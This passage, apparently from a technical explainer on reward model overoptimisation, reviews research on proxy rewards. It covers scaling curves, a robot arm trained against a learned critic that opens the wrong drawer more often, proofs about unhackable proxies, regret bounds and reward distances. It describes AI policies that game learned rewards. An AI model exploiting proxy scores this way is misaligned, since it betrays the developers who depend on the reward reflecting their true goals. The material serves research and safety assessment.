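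Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar amount of optimisation, so developers can't apply a budget in nats from one method to the other.

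These experiments used GPT-3 models and defined the gold model's labels as correct, so they leave out errors that human labellers make, such as overlooking the warehouse's glass door.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to them. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore does not avoid the problem. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not make true quality rise and then fall. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting with it does no harm. Under other conditions, true quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

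Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of comparison data can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality is at most:

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K the divergence, σ the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p the share of possible answers that suit a particular prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term in the brackets is about 8.7, so increasing the divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit further. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise this threshold by only about 0.7 nats.

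The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while one based on ln M explained 99.0%. This is good evidence that more data helps slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The formula also describes only average quality, which can rise even as a policy makes some rare, dangerous kind of choice more often.

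### A robot that passes both usual checks

Developers commonly trust a robot's reward model if it scores successes above failures and the policy succeeds more often after training against it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that a reward model can pass both checks while the policy gets worse in another way.

Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate of wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own measure of task completion supplied the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. On a physical arm, policies trained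 against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

Robometer's overall accuracy hid this weakness. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, and its accuracy on those was about 91%. On wrong-drawer failures, which made up 17% of all failures, its accuracy was only 54%. The overall figure was therefore 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

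Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the ideal outcome of training with a penalty on divergence. Training multiplies the probability of each behaviour in proportion to e^(r/λ), where r is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, a kind of behaviour becomes more common when its average score exceeds that of the behaviours it can replace. Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

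Developers can use this as a check before training. They run the initial policy, label its attempts, and compare the average score of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. It needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. In one task, where the arm had to stack a particular cube, the check gave a warning, and training then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%.

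The warehouse company could check in the same way whether paths that block fire exits score above the average for their jobs. However, it can only label dangers that someone has already identified. The average is also a poor guide under strong optimisation, which favours the paths with the highest scores. If 99% of exit-blocking paths score badly but 1% outscore everything else, the check would miss the problem, and a strong optimiser could still find that 1%.

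### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A company would not need to limit optimisation if raising the proxy reward could never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

In one example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always makes a definite choice about each room.

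That second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 point under both reward functions. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 1.5 under the true reward but only 0.5 under the proxy, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions randomly, this holds only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them values all policies equally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction of change in those frequencies that increases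 it fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other. A reward model fitted to a finite set of human comparisons will almost never match the direction of the intended reward exactly.

The proof requires that the policy can be varied slightly in every direction, so it does not apply to a finite set of policies, for which useful unhackable proxies always exist. A company could therefore restrict the robot to 200 approved routes and compare the scorer's ranking of them with people's ranking. It would have to do this for each relevant situation, because a route may be safe only when the aisle is empty.

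The definition is also very strict, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as an optimised policy earning less true reward than the policy it started from. Under that definition, whether the robot arm hacked its reward depends on how heavily the true reward penalises opening the wrong drawer. The arm improved if there is no penalty, but it earns about the same true reward as it started with if the penalty is as large as the reward for a success.

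### From test error to regret

*Regret* is the true reward lost by using a policy instead of the best one available. According to Luo and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with low prediction error does not necessarily lead to low regret. A general reason, given in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), is that a test set can establish a reward model's accuracy only on data like the test data, and optimisation changes the data the model has to score.

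Suppose the true and learned rewards both run from 0 to 1, and the model gives a reward of 1 to a path whose true reward is 0. If that path makes up one in a million test cases, it adds only 0.000001 to the average test error. But a policy that is free to choose any path can choose this one every time, so its regret could be as high as 1.

Test error does limit regret if the policy cannot move too far from the test data. Let ε be the average error on the test distribution, and suppose no policy under consideration can make any path more than C times as likely as it was there. The average error on such a policy's paths is then at most Cε. The model could overvalue its preferred policy by that much and undervalue the truly best one by the same amount, so:

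regret ≤ 2Cε

With ε = 0.001 and C = 64, the limit is 0.128. If nothing restricts the policy, C depends on the rarest input in the test distribution. For a scorer with 10²⁰ possible inputs, like the ten-measurement network described earlier, C would be 10²⁰ even if the test distribution gave them all equal probability. No practical test could make ε small enough to compensate.

### Why an accurate model can be a poor teacher

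A reward model can rank every output correctly and still be a poor training signal if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study *reward variance*, which is large when a reward model gives clearly different scores to the outputs a policy is likely to produce. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce a good output or a bad one. Scores of 1 and 0 give a variance of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same ranking but a variance of only 0.000025.

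Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. This limit grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so the drop in this example would raise it about 22 times. They also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. One reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Training with it improved the policy more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, including ones that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

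The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical answers but give nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model for training one policy may be a poor choice for another. This could partly explain why benchmark scores predicted the results of training so badly in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Best-of-n selection does not have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

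Low variance mostly slows a policy's improvement, which is not dangerous in itself but could become so if developers responded by training for much longer against an imperfect model. More importantly for safety, Razin and colleagues also report that reward models tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on answers from other sources but less accurate on the policy's own answers. An assessor should therefore ask for test pairs from the policy being trained.

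### What a distance between reward functions would certify

All the tests so far depend on which policies or outputs somebody has tried. A mathematical distance between the learned reward and the true one could instead bound the harm from every policy, including those nobody has found yet.

One such distance is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It compares rewards for individual steps, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation. It first removes differences that have no effect on which policy is better, such as a bonus for entering an aisle that the robot in effect pays back on leaving. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

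D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, while 0.98 gives 0.1 and −1 gives 1. If developers find the best policy for the learned reward, its regret under the true reward R is at most:

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. K is a coverage factor, like C above, and limits how much more often a policy takes any step than that step appears in the comparison data. If the data cover all steps equally, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is about 41 million for a warehouse grid with 3,200 states and 4 actions. With K that large and every true reward equal to 1 or −1, D would have to be below about 3 in a billion for this bound to rule anything out.

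STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) has a stronger guarantee. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy change raises the learned reward, the regret is at most a constant times the STARC distance. Regret here is measured as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. They also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some policy change would raise the learned reward but lose a lot of true reward. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically. EPIC lacks these properties because its bound depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies are almost equally good.

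In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. It was less reliable as an absolute measure. In a simulation of a moving arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, but an assessor who required a distance below 0.5 would have rejected a perfect model. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC becomes unreliable when many possible steps are missing from the sample, and that the STARC distances Skalse and colleagues tested need much more computation.

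If a company could prove that its reward model was a small STARC distance from the true reward, it could certify that no optimiser would do much harm by following the model in that environment. But it would need the true reward as a function, and nobody has one for human preferences. The proofs behind this guarantee also assume a finite number of states and actions.

A more practical use would be to compare two versions of a reward model. If a retrained version were very close to the frozen one, the policies it ranked highest could not be much worse when scored by the frozen model. The comparison could be useful evidence under a predetermined change control plan, although it would not reveal errors that both versions shared.

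### Remedies

The most common remedy is to limit how far the policy diverges from its starting point. This usually slows the damage but doesn't correct the errors that cause it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. In *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures grew with divergence at every checkpoint.

A reward model may fail even at a very small divergence. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step training run. The recorded divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007 nats. On a larger set of 320 cases, the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than before training, and its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

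However, the recorded divergence is hard to accept as it stands. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.007 nats over whole answers could change the average accuracy of sampled answers by at most about 6 percentage points. The training software may instead have recorded an average per token, which would make the divergence about 2 nats for a 300-token answer. A divergence budget therefore means little unless it specifies whether it applies to a token, an answer or a complete job.

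Another remedy is to use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Suppose the robot may take a path only if three models all score it above standing still, and each model wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous paths. Only one dangerous path in a million would get through if their errors were independent, but at least one in 1,000 would if all three shared a tenth of their errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors, so some sharing is likely. A company that wants an ensemble to add much protection should therefore use different base models and labellers.

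*Pessimistic* scoring subtracts a penalty when the model is uncertain, for example in proportion to how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which training on the ordinary reward estimate can fail, while training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant cases well enough. The method depends on the models being uncertain where they are wrong. If none has learned to recognise a glass door, they may score a path through it at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and the penalty will be tiny. Pessimism can also make the robot avoid good paths just because they are unusual.

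Developers can sometimes remove a known error from the reward itself. Luo and colleagues used the simulator to put every object the instruction did not mention back in its original position, then rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer therefore no longer looked like progress. After training, wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, compared with 10.9 without the repair, and success improved by 14.1 points. This is strong evidence for targeted repair, but the method requires a simulator and a clear description of the error.

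The remaining option is to retrain the reward model on new judgements of the policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same gain. Their calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation with diminishing gains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adapts the reward model during training, using the policy's internal states. It gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

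Retraining the reward model deals with the cause more directly than limiting divergence does, because people judge the outputs that the policy has learned to produce. The reward model is then no longer frozen, so each version needs its own tests. The final version can still have errors that another round of training would exploit.

### A claim that includes the optimiser

A claim about a reward model's failure rate under optimisation therefore has to name the model, the optimiser, the amount of optimisation and the domain. For the warehouse scorer, the claims might look like this:

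| | Choosing a path in the robot | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of the frozen bundle | The same version |
| Optimiser | Takes the highest-scoring candidate | A named training method and starting policy |
| Budget | 64 candidates per job | 40 rounds of training, and at most 3 nats per path |
| Domain | One warehouse and one version of the planner | One simulator and one set of training jobs |
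| Claim | At most 1 dangerous choice in 1,000 jobs | At most a stated share of training runs produce an unacceptable policy |
| Evidence | About 3,000 complete jobs with no dangerous choice | Separate training runs, with people labelling each policy's own paths |

The company can adjust the claim about choosing paths for a moderate change in the number of candidates without running new tests. If it raised the number from 64 to 256 and the planner still drew candidates independently, no path could become more than four times as likely to be chosen. The limit would therefore rise to 4 dangerous choices in 1,000 jobs. A new planner would still require new tests.

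The claim about training is much harder to support, because each training run counts as only one test. If five runs all produced acceptable policies, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs would still be 45%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 runs with no failures. It would usually be cheaper for the company to freeze one trained policy, test it on thousands of jobs and make the safety claim about that policy, with an independent monitor to stop the robot when the policy is wrong.
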